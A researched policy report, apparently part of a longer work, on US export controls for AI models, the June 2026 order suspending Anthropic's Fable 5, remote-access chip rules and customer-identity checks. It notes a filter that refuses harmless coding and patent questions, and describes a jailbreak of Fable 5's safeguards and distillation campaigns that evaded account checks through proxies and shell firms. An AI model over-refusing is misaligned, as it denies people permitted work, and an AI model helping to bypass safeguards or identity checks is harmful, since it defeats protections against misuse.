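Commerce could narrow the exclusion, as it has for two other kinds of file. The EAR still covers some published encryption software unless its source code meets extra conditions. It also covers files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Like the gun files, model weights do nothing until someone loads them into a machine. Commerce could add a paragraph covering the weights of models above a certain capability, although it would have to defend the rule against free-speech objections. The rule would bind Meta but hardly affect Moonshot,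 whose weights originate in China.

### The one control written for weights

The Biden administration created the first export control on model weights in January 2025, during its last full week in office. Its AI Diffusion Rule dealt mainly with chips but also added category 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the category covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure China later used in its draft controls. BIS chose computing power as a rough measure of capability. The threshold was about double what the most advanced models had used by then, so no existing model needed a licence.

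A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. BIS would normally have refused if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany. Companies from the partner countries could have received weights without a licence if they stored them in a sufficiently secure facility. The rule also exempted permanent employees of American and partner-country companies from the deemed-export requirement, so an American laboratory could have kept its foreign engineers working on its own model.

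BIS left open weights out of the control and exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than a developer would need to match the best open model. This was a sensible way to avoid restricting weights when people could download something equally good, but it meant that every strong open release, including a Chinese one, could have freed some American closed models from the licence requirement.

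A company could also build a closed model on top of an open one. Its version came under the control only if the company's additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of the total. If the original open model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the company would have had to add more than 1 × 10²⁶ of its own, because

1 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁶ + 1 × 10²⁶) = 25%.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also covered closed weights that foreign companies trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US export law. On paper, a Chinese laboratory that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to transfer the weights, but it could have avoided the requirement by publishing them.

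The Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply with most of it. It took effect on 13 January 2025, with a compliance deadline of 15 May for most requirements, according to a decision by the GAO, the investigative office of Congress. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* reported that BIS had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule but had not yet published the formal notice needed to change the regulations.

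The legal status of 4E091 therefore became unclear. *Harvard Law Review* treats the rule as rescinded in May 2025, but *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wrote after the June 2026 order, describes it as "unenforced" after an announcement that Commerce would rescind it. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the GAO to decide whether the press release counted as a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In practice, no American company has had to treat 4E091 as a working control since May 2025.

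### The order that shut down Fable 5

Officials therefore had no working category for weights when they wanted to restrict an AI model in June 2026, so they used a letter instead. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

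Three days later, officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the order by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to have a licence to export either model to any country or to any foreign person "wherever located". That included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

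Because Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, it switched off both models for everybody. An IP address may suggest that a user is in Chicago, but not whether she is American or French. Even a good check would have left the company at risk of violating the order. If a model has 400,000 foreign users and a check wrongly passes 1% of them, 4,000 people covered by the order still have access.

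Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The software developer Simon Willison was running a program that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. His log, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), shows a reply just before 9:58 pm Eastern time and an error message a minute later. The letter had arrived 4 hours and 38 minutes before the model became unavailable, and Anthropic's older models kept working.

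#### The return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the model could go back to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained under the order. Officials thus restored Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, first, presumably because they could name everyone who would receive it.

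Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter contains no criteria for restoring the requirement and no right to a hearing or appeal.

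The company also trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers at CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic admits that the new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. A lawyer writing for the firm Steptoe had already seen Fable 5 refuse bland questions about drug patents, and found it "even touchier than before" after its return.

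#### Why the company obeyed

The order was very fast for a government action. Anthropic could cut off access to the models by itself, so Commerce did not have to find the users or persuade a judge. A case under the ICTS rules would probably have taken months.

Anthropic also had a lot to lose. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion. Reuters reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic publicly called the order a misunderstanding and said it was disproportionate, but obeyed it the same evening. A company in this position may well obey an order it expects to defeat in court, so the government's practical power over a firm can exceed its legal power, at least for a few weeks.

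OpenAI limited access without such an order. Spencer Fane reports that the company released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request. Steptoe reports that about 20 organisations had access to the flagship version, and quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

Restricting Anthropic did not stop other models from doing what Fable 5 had done. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is a Chinese company, so Lutnick's letter could not affect its model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. According to Rozenshtein, the government's position was that the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was grave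 and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. If the bypass had given users access to the stronger hacking skills of Mythos 5, shutting down Anthropic's service would have removed a capability that people could not easily get elsewhere.

#### What it cost lawful users

Most people who lost Fable 5 had done nothing wrong, and many were Americans, whom the order did not cover. The cybersecurity teams with access to Mythos 5 lost a defensive tool for two weeks. Axios reported that the loss also stunted the cyber capabilities of allied countries.

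Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 had little protection. Spencer Fane notes that contracts for online services usually provide credits for brief outages and a right to cancel after very long ones. An 18-day shutdown on government orders falls between the two. Customers received no notice from Commerce and had no say in when the model came back. The firm now recommends that companies require suppliers to show they can switch to another model.

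Such a ban could also lock many of a laboratory's own engineers, those on temporary visas, out of its best models. Rozenshtein observes that these might include the people it needs to fix the problem that worried the government. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that the ban locks out most of the laboratories' engineers. This overstates the effect, because foreign-born citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the EAR.

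The shutdown also gave competitors that offer downloadable models a selling point. The day after the order, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and share it, and advertised borderless access. Graylin and Rosenwasser consider this a reply to Washington. Zhipu almost certainly trained the model before the order, so the order influenced at most the release date and the advertising.

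### Whether using a model is an export

Whether the law allowed this order depends on what Anthropic exports when a foreigner uses its model. Rozenshtein distinguishes the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

Export-control law applies most clearly to model weights. They are the technology itself, so sending them to a foreign company would be an export, and giving a foreign engineer direct access to them would probably be a deemed export. But a control on weights alone would affect some of Anthropic's staff and almost none of its customers.

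Some of a model's answers might also qualify as controlled technology. The EAR define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 gave a user in Moscow instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, Commerce could argue that Anthropic had exported those instructions. This argument is a weak justification for shutting down the whole service, since most people ask for help with ordinary things such as spreadsheets and essays. *Harvard Law Review* adds that Lutnick's letter covered the models and did not mention individual answers. To justify a shutdown this way, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards were so weak that only a complete ban could keep dangerous answers from foreigners.

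The order therefore seems to depend on treating access itself as an export, which earlier practice does not support. IAPS lists opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS declined to treat cloud services as something it could control. In a 2016 rule discussed in *Harvard Law Review*, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology is not a release. A Fable 5 customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

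Commerce's best reply is to point to distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies use it to copy abilities from its models. If a customer with enough access can copy part of a model's ability, providing that access might amount to a slow release of the technology.

The EAR's treatment of ordinary software counts against this reply. Giving a foreigner in the United States source code, which programmers write and read, can be a deemed export. Giving them object code, the version that a computer runs, is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. *Harvard Law Review* argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

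The comparison is strongest for foreigners inside the United States, because the object-code exception applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code abroad is still an export. For a customer in Paris, Commerce would have to show that the model itself had left the country. According to IAPS, the letter applied to sending or taking the model out of the country, but Anthropic had sent only the model's answers.

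The powers that Lutnick cited also fit the order poorly. One is a rule about military intelligence users in a limited group of countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign person. The other lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Members of Congress were asking about the order within a week, and described it as a "significant new application" of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

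Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the letter to members of Congress. According to S&P Global, he told them that it rested on the government's own evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". That may explain why officials wanted to act, but it does not explain how using a model counts as exporting it.

Three days after the order, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face but doubted that remote use is an export. *Harvard Law Review* calls it a considerable stretch to treat an exchange with Fable 5 as a release of the model's technology, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June also disputes that access is a release. The *Review*'s assessment seems right for ordinary customers. Commerce has a good argument that export-control law covers weights and a possible one that it covers particular answers, but neither supports cutting off every non-American.

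### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had started to address this gap before the Anthropic order. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS control remote access to an item as well as its export. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they cannot buy. IAPS cites reports suggesting that rented American computing power could raise China's total supply of advanced AI computing by about 60% in 2026.

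The Senate has its own version. Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) announced it in December 2025. IAPS compares the two, and the differences matter a great deal for AI models:

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access BIS could control | Any foreign person | Governments, organisations and people under the jurisdiction of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
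| What they access | Any item subject to US export law | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| How they access it | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |

The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *Remote Access Security Act* would cover a foreign person who accesses an item over the internet from a location other than the item's, if the Commerce Secretary determines that its use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. After such a determination, the Act would cover a bank in Paris that uses Fable 5. The House text would give an order like the one of June 2026 a much firmer basis.

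The Senate text would not cover the bank, because France is not a listed country and a finished AI service is different from rented computing infrastructure. Both versions would cover a Chinese laboratory that rented a cluster of advanced chips in Virginia. IAPS thinks the Senate definition is too narrow even for cases like this, because the laboratory could train its model through a managed service instead of renting the chips directly. It recommends adding such services, but warns that a bill covering all online software could give the government sweeping power over ordinary programs.

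Neither version would do much about open-weight models. Published weights are outside the EAR, so BIS could not restrict remote access to them. An American cloud company could keep serving Kimi K3 to customers in Paris, unless its chips brought the service under the rules in some other way. The House bill would mainly give the government more power over American companies that keep their weights private, which can already shut off access if officials order them to.

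The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee after the House vote. IAPS was still proposing changes to the committee's text after the June order. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it. Commerce has issued a separate rule restricting China's remote access to advanced computing. Kurland (2026) discusses that rule in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*.

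### Why the Entity List does not stop a download

Export law is even less suited to banning foreign models, because it restricts what leaves the United States, not Chinese models coming in. The Entity List most often causes confusion, because it restricts only what people send to the listed organisations. An American chip company selling to a listed laboratory has to apply for a licence, even for a product it could sell without one to an unlisted buyer in the same country.

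The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and Hugging Face used it in July to investigate a break-in to its own systems. The weights went from a Chinese company to an American one. Hugging Face ran them on its own machines and sent nothing to Zhipu, so it had no reason to apply for a licence under the listing.

An American host can offer GLM-5.2 to American customers for the same reason. The host's engineers could also improve the model and publish the result, because published software is outside the EAR no matter who downloads it. They would need to be more careful about sending Zhipu a private copy of unpublished code.

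Zhipu's own hosted service is different, because customers send information to it. Suppose an American manufacturer pastes the unpublished design of a new engine part into a chatbot that runs on Zhipu's servers in China. The manufacturer has sent the design abroad to a company on the Entity List, so it may well have made an export that needed a licence. If it ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead, the design would stay on them. Export law therefore gives American businesses a reason to download a Chinese model rather than use the developer's hosted service.

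A listing can still discourage use. A cautious legal department may not want to explain to customers why the company relies on a blacklisted supplier. The Axios source who expected the 2025 listings to cut off American access may have been thinking of this deterrent effect. Zhipu's case suggests that the effect is limited, at least among technical users. A listed laboratory may also find it harder to get the American chips and software it needs for its next model, which could eventually make its releases less attractive.

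To ban Americans from using GLM-5.2, the government would have to regulate what they obtain from abroad or what they do at home. The ICTS rules are the closest existing tool. Treasury sanctions, which restrict dealings with named foreign parties, could also go further than the Entity List, but they rest on the same emergency-powers law as the ICTS rules, which exempts informational materials.

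## Whether providers can know their customers

A host can obey an order to drop a model without knowing anything about its customers. If the government allows the model but forbids certain people to use it, the host has to find out which of its customers are forbidden. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans in June 2026, so it shut out both. A provider that could tell its customers apart could obey a much narrower order.

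Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require providers to do this sorting. Banks have worked under such rules for decades, and since 2024 the US government has tried to extend them to companies that rent out computing power.

### What a check establishes

The simplest check verifies a customer's identity. The customer photographs a passport and then their own face, and software compares the two. If the check works, the provider knows that the passport's owner was in front of the camera when the account was opened, but not who will use the account later, since the owner may share the password or sell the account.

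Providers judge a customer's location from their internet address, phone number and payment card. A virtual private network can disguise the internet address, and the rules often depend on something other than location. For a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dublin, for example, an export rule may depend on where the parent company has its headquarters.

When the customer is a company, the provider needs to know who owns it. The provider can ask for registration papers and look up the shareholders, but these may themselves be companies in countries with secret registers. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their real owners to a new federal register, so a provider can't rely on that register to learn who owns a company in Delaware.

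Purpose is the hardest thing to check, because the provider mostly has to take the customer's word for it. A biology student with a genuine passport and a university address would pass the other three checks whether she wanted to design a vaccine or a weapon. The provider can check her stated purpose against how she later uses the model, but that requires monitoring her after she has been approved.

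### How well the checks work in banking

American banks must obtain a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. For most companies, they must also identify anyone who owns at least 25% and one person who runs the business. If five partners own 20% each, none meets the ownership threshold, so the bank might record only the manager.

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested a related set of checks for *Global Shell Games* (2012). Posing as consultants, they emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries and asked for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. International standards require such firms to identify their clients. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed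 the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The experiment measured only what firms asked for by email, and some might have asked for more before completing the sale. But a cloud provider that checks a company's papers may be relying on a formation firm's poor identity checks.

Large banks with expensive compliance departments also fail to catch criminal customers. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to commit money laundering, the US Justice Department found that the bank's automatic monitoring had not covered $18.3 trillion in transactions over about six years, or 92% of its volume. Three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through TD accounts. The bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties, but only after the money had gone through.

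Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimates that the whole system reduces criminal finances by less than 0.1% and costs businesses more than a hundred times what governments recover from criminals. The first figure probably understates the benefit, because it counts seized money but not crimes that people abandoned for lack of anywhere to put the proceeds. Bank records also help the police reconstruct crimes. Still, these results make it unreasonable to expect KYC to keep a determined criminal group out of every bank.

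Discovering a customer's false identity late is a bigger problem for an AI provider than for a bank. Stolen money usually has to stay in the financial system to be useful, so a bank can still freeze it. Closing an AI account doesn't take back a dangerous answer, or a million answers collected to train another model, so the provider's check has to work before the customer gets the answers.

### The cloud proposal of 2024

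In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, such as Amazon and Microsoft. Each company would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers and their real owners. It would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to run similar programmes.

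The proposal set no minimum rental size and covered free trials, so a student in Nairobi renting a server for an hour would have faced the check. In practice, many Americans would have faced it too, because a provider has to learn something about every customer to tell which ones are foreign. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

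These rules covered services on which customers could run software of their own choice, so they would not have applied to ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, where OpenAI chooses the software. A provider would have had to check a Chinese customer who rented a server and installed a model, but might not have had to check one who used the same model through a host's website.

Commerce has apparently never finalized the proposal, which rested on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021, at the end of his first term. It dealt with identifying foreign cloud customers, so the government may still be able to revive that part of the proposal. The second was a Biden order on AI. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, which removed the main basis for the duty to report on large training runs.

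### Checks by the Chinese buyer

The first of the 2026 chip rules makes companies in China responsible for checking customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, made it easier to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The bureau previously presumed that it would refuse a licence, but it now considers each application individually if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

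One condition is that the Chinese recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The application must describe these procedures and the site's physical security, and commit the recipient to limiting what it rents to its own customers. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

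BIS trusts recipients to vet their own customers much more than it trusts exporters to test their own chips. An independent laboratory has to test the chips in the United States before they are exported. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial interest in any party to the deal. The rule's summary of the licence conditions doesn't mention a similar independence requirement for whoever checks the users. A Chinese data centre earns money from each customer it accepts, so it would have little reason to look closely if the Chinese military wanted to use the chips through a civilian company, and it might be afraid to refuse.

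BIS plans to confirm "relevant elements" of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It can compare the list of users with its own intelligence and refuse the next licence if a name is missing. Refusal is a serious threat to a buyer who wants more chips, but much less so to one who expects this shipment to be the last, because chips already delivered will keep working.

### The November 2026 rule

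A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia instead of importing them. Before November 2026, American export law largely allowed this, because BIS did not treat cloud services as exports. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the new rule narrows that position but does not fully reverse it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule on 19 November, and it took effect the same day. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence", so the rule applies to ordinary AI chips.

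#### Who needs a licence

The rule covers companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS already used this test for physical shipments. In guidance dated 31 May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), it reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to such companies. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* advised exporters to identify a customer's parent before shipping anything, because the customer's own address is not enough.

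The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now also requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that directly or indirectly provides these companies with "a significant volume of computing power". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP) at one data centre or across several linked ones. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

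TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The threshold is therefore equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200 chips.

That is a large installation for a university but a small one for a leading AI laboratory. If each of the 758 chips performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, together they would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft controls. A laboratory would have to rent far more chips to build a leading model from scratch, but it could do a great deal with 700 if it only wanted to run or retrain existing models.

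#### What data centres have to find out

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes this as requiring overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies from places such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

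A supplier can't protect itself by choosing not to investigate a customer. Under US export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a person deliberately avoids the facts. If a new company with two employees orders 5,000 chips and pays from a Shanghai account, a seller who asks no questions may still "know" where the computing power is going. But a seller who investigates properly and finds nothing has a good defence, even if a well-disguised customer turns out to be Chinese.

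The rule still applies after the sale. If a data centre in Jakarta buys chips for Indonesian customers and later rents a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the change needs a licence. Morrison Foerster explains that this holds even if that party took no part in the original purchase.

Data centres that already sold this much computing power to covered companies before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". This gives Washington leverage over companies that it could not easily fine, such as an operator in Johor that may have no American bank account to seize but will want to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips.

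The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social network. A data centre that relies on this exemption has to know both who its customer is and what the customer is doing, because the same chips can run a shopping recommender and later train a language model.

#### The five added countries

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

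The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, helps explain the choice of countries. Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and later visited Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Nvidia knew it was selling to Megaspeed, but it was unclear who Megaspeed's customers were and where the chips had gone.

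Officials also disagreed about how to act on the information they had. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China.

#### What the rule leaves out

The November rule controls exports, re-exports and transfers inside foreign countries, so a Chinese company that rents a cluster of chips that has never left Virginia seems to fall outside the new requirement. The abandoned cloud proposal would have made the cluster's American owner identify that customer, and the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict the rental. Until one of them becomes law, US rules are stricter for a data centre in Malaysia than for one in Virginia.

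The rule also doesn't restrict models. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule formally removed 4E091, the unused export category for model weights, which settles the doubts about whether that control was still in force. A Malaysian host can serve Kimi K3 to any number of Malaysians. The rule affects the host only if its Chinese customers together use enough computing power to trigger it.

BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may change the details. Comments are likely to address the threshold and how linked data centres are counted, since an operator with many small sites might have to add them together.

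### How AI companies check their users

AI companies began to restrict customers before any law required them to. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there either, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. A Singapore firm owned by a Chinese group is therefore barred despite its Singapore address, though it might still get access by lying about its ownership.

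Under a 50% rule, Chinese companies may still control a firm without owning a majority, for example if they own 49% of it and also supply its software, its managers and most of its revenue. The headquarters test in the November rule can miss companies that relocate. The agent company Manus moved from China to Singapore, but the move didn't change who had built it. A rule can test for share ownership, headquarters or actual control, and each extra test catches more disguised customers but requires more investigation.

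Individuals can usually open an account easily, and an email address, phone number or payment card may be enough. Companies check users more strictly before giving them access to stronger models. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using some of its advanced models through its API. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security workers prove their identity and then use its models for defensive work with fewer interruptions.

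Providers have released the most restricted models, such as Mythos 5 and, at first, the flagship version of GPT-5.6, only to a short list of approved organisations. Staff can investigate 20 organisations by telephone, but not the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT, so identity checks on ordinary users have to be largely automatic.

Many users also reach a model through another company. A business may use Claude through Amazon's cloud, where Amazon opened the account and holds the billing records. A programmer may use it through a coding tool whose maker pays one large monthly bill. The developer can require these companies to exclude certain countries, but it depends on them to check their users, as BIS depends on the Chinese buyer.

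### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic gave the most detailed public account of what can get past these checks. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The laboratories dispute that they did anything improper, and Anthropic sells competing models, so its numbers remain allegations.

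Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek is the most famous of the three but accounts for less than 1% of the total. Some 150,000 answers might help to train a model in a narrow skill, but we can't conclude from the number alone that DeepSeek copied a large part of Claude.

The averages help to explain why the campaigns were hard to notice:

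16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 667 exchanges per account.

A programmer who uses an AI model all day could easily send that many requests in a few weeks. A request limit low enough to stop these accounts would also stop many of Anthropic's best customers. Anthropic therefore had to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, similar prompts and requests that arrived in a coordinated pattern.

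Anthropic reported that the laboratories had bought access through commercial proxy services, which resell Claude and other models in places where the developers don't offer them. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, another took its place. Anthropic identified the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. MiniMax then switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which suggests that a provider can observe a campaign for some time without being able to stop it.

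Stronger identity checks would have made the network more expensive to run. If each account had needed its own identity document, the operator would have had to obtain thousands of them, and anyone who lent or sold an identity could have revealed the scheme. But a laboratory that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power may be willing to pay for the documents. It can also use a shell company, which has no real business of its own, or send its requests through a legitimate firm that doesn't ask what they are for. An identity check then identifies only the intermediary, and the pattern of requests may be the only evidence of who is behind it.

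Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are probably more useful against someone copying a model's abilities than against someone asking a single dangerous question. Copying takes a large number of answers, so the provider has many chances to notice it, whereas a check meant to stop someone from getting one toxin recipe has to work the first time. If Anthropic had found the accounts after a tenth of the exchanges, the laboratories would have obtained 1.6 million answers instead of 16 million.

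### False alarms

Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms when forbidden users are rare. Suppose that a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to people whom it must refuse. Its check catches 99% of forbidden users and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It then finds

100 × 0.99 = 99 forbidden users,

and flags

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 innocent ones.

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts belong to a forbidden user. If the provider closes them all, about 101 innocent people lose their accounts for each forbidden user removed.

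The provider can investigate flagged accounts before closing them. At half an hour each, the 10,098 flagged accounts would take 5,049 hours, or nearly three years for one full-time employee. A company as large as OpenAI could afford that many times over. A small host with 15 employees probably couldn't, and would be tempted to close the accounts without investigating or to refuse whole countries.

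A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent, 98 forbidden users and about 100 innocent ones would still be flagged, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an Iranian student in Berlin who uses a virtual private network and has an unusual identity document may look suspicious to both checks for the same harmless reasons.

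Forbidden users can also try again after being rejected. If each attempt has a 99% chance of rejection, a network that made 24,000 attempts would get about 240 accounts. In practice, repeat attempts are harder when the provider recognises a face or card it has seen before, which is one reason to keep records of rejected applicants as well as accepted ones.

Alarms are much more reliable for data centres. If a regulator examines only 2,000 customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and 100 of them are forbidden, the same check finds 99 forbidden customers and wrongly flags 19. More than four-fifths of the alarms are correct, and the regulator has time to spend a week on each. The November rule's high threshold leaves many small customers unchecked, but it concentrates the checking on a group in which forbidden users are likely to be common.

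### Customers nobody checks

Customers can get around a threshold by splitting their rentals among several operators. A Chinese company that wants 2,800 H200s could rent 700 from each of four operators with no links between their data centres. No operator would provide a significant amount by itself or necessarily know about the others, so only somebody who saw all four contracts could add them up. Banks have the same difficulty with customers who split a large cash deposit into small ones, and US law makes the splitting itself a crime. A rule for computing power could also make splitting a crime, or it could require operators to report smaller rentals to a central office, although that office would hold a lot of confidential business information.

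Small customers may matter most when the concern is misuse rather than competition with China. A gang that uses a model to write fraudulent emails, or a person who wants help with a poison, needs far fewer than 758 chips. Their provider is a chatbot company or a small host, and the 2026 chip rules require neither to identify them.

Resellers add companies between a data centre and the people who use its machines. A data centre may rent its machines to a host, which serves a model through a service such as OpenRouter, which sells access to the maker of an app. The data centre knows the host, the host knows OpenRouter, and the app's maker may know its user only by an email address. A rule could require each company to pass its customers' identities up the chain. The companies would resist, because a supplier could use a reseller's customer list to sell to those customers directly.

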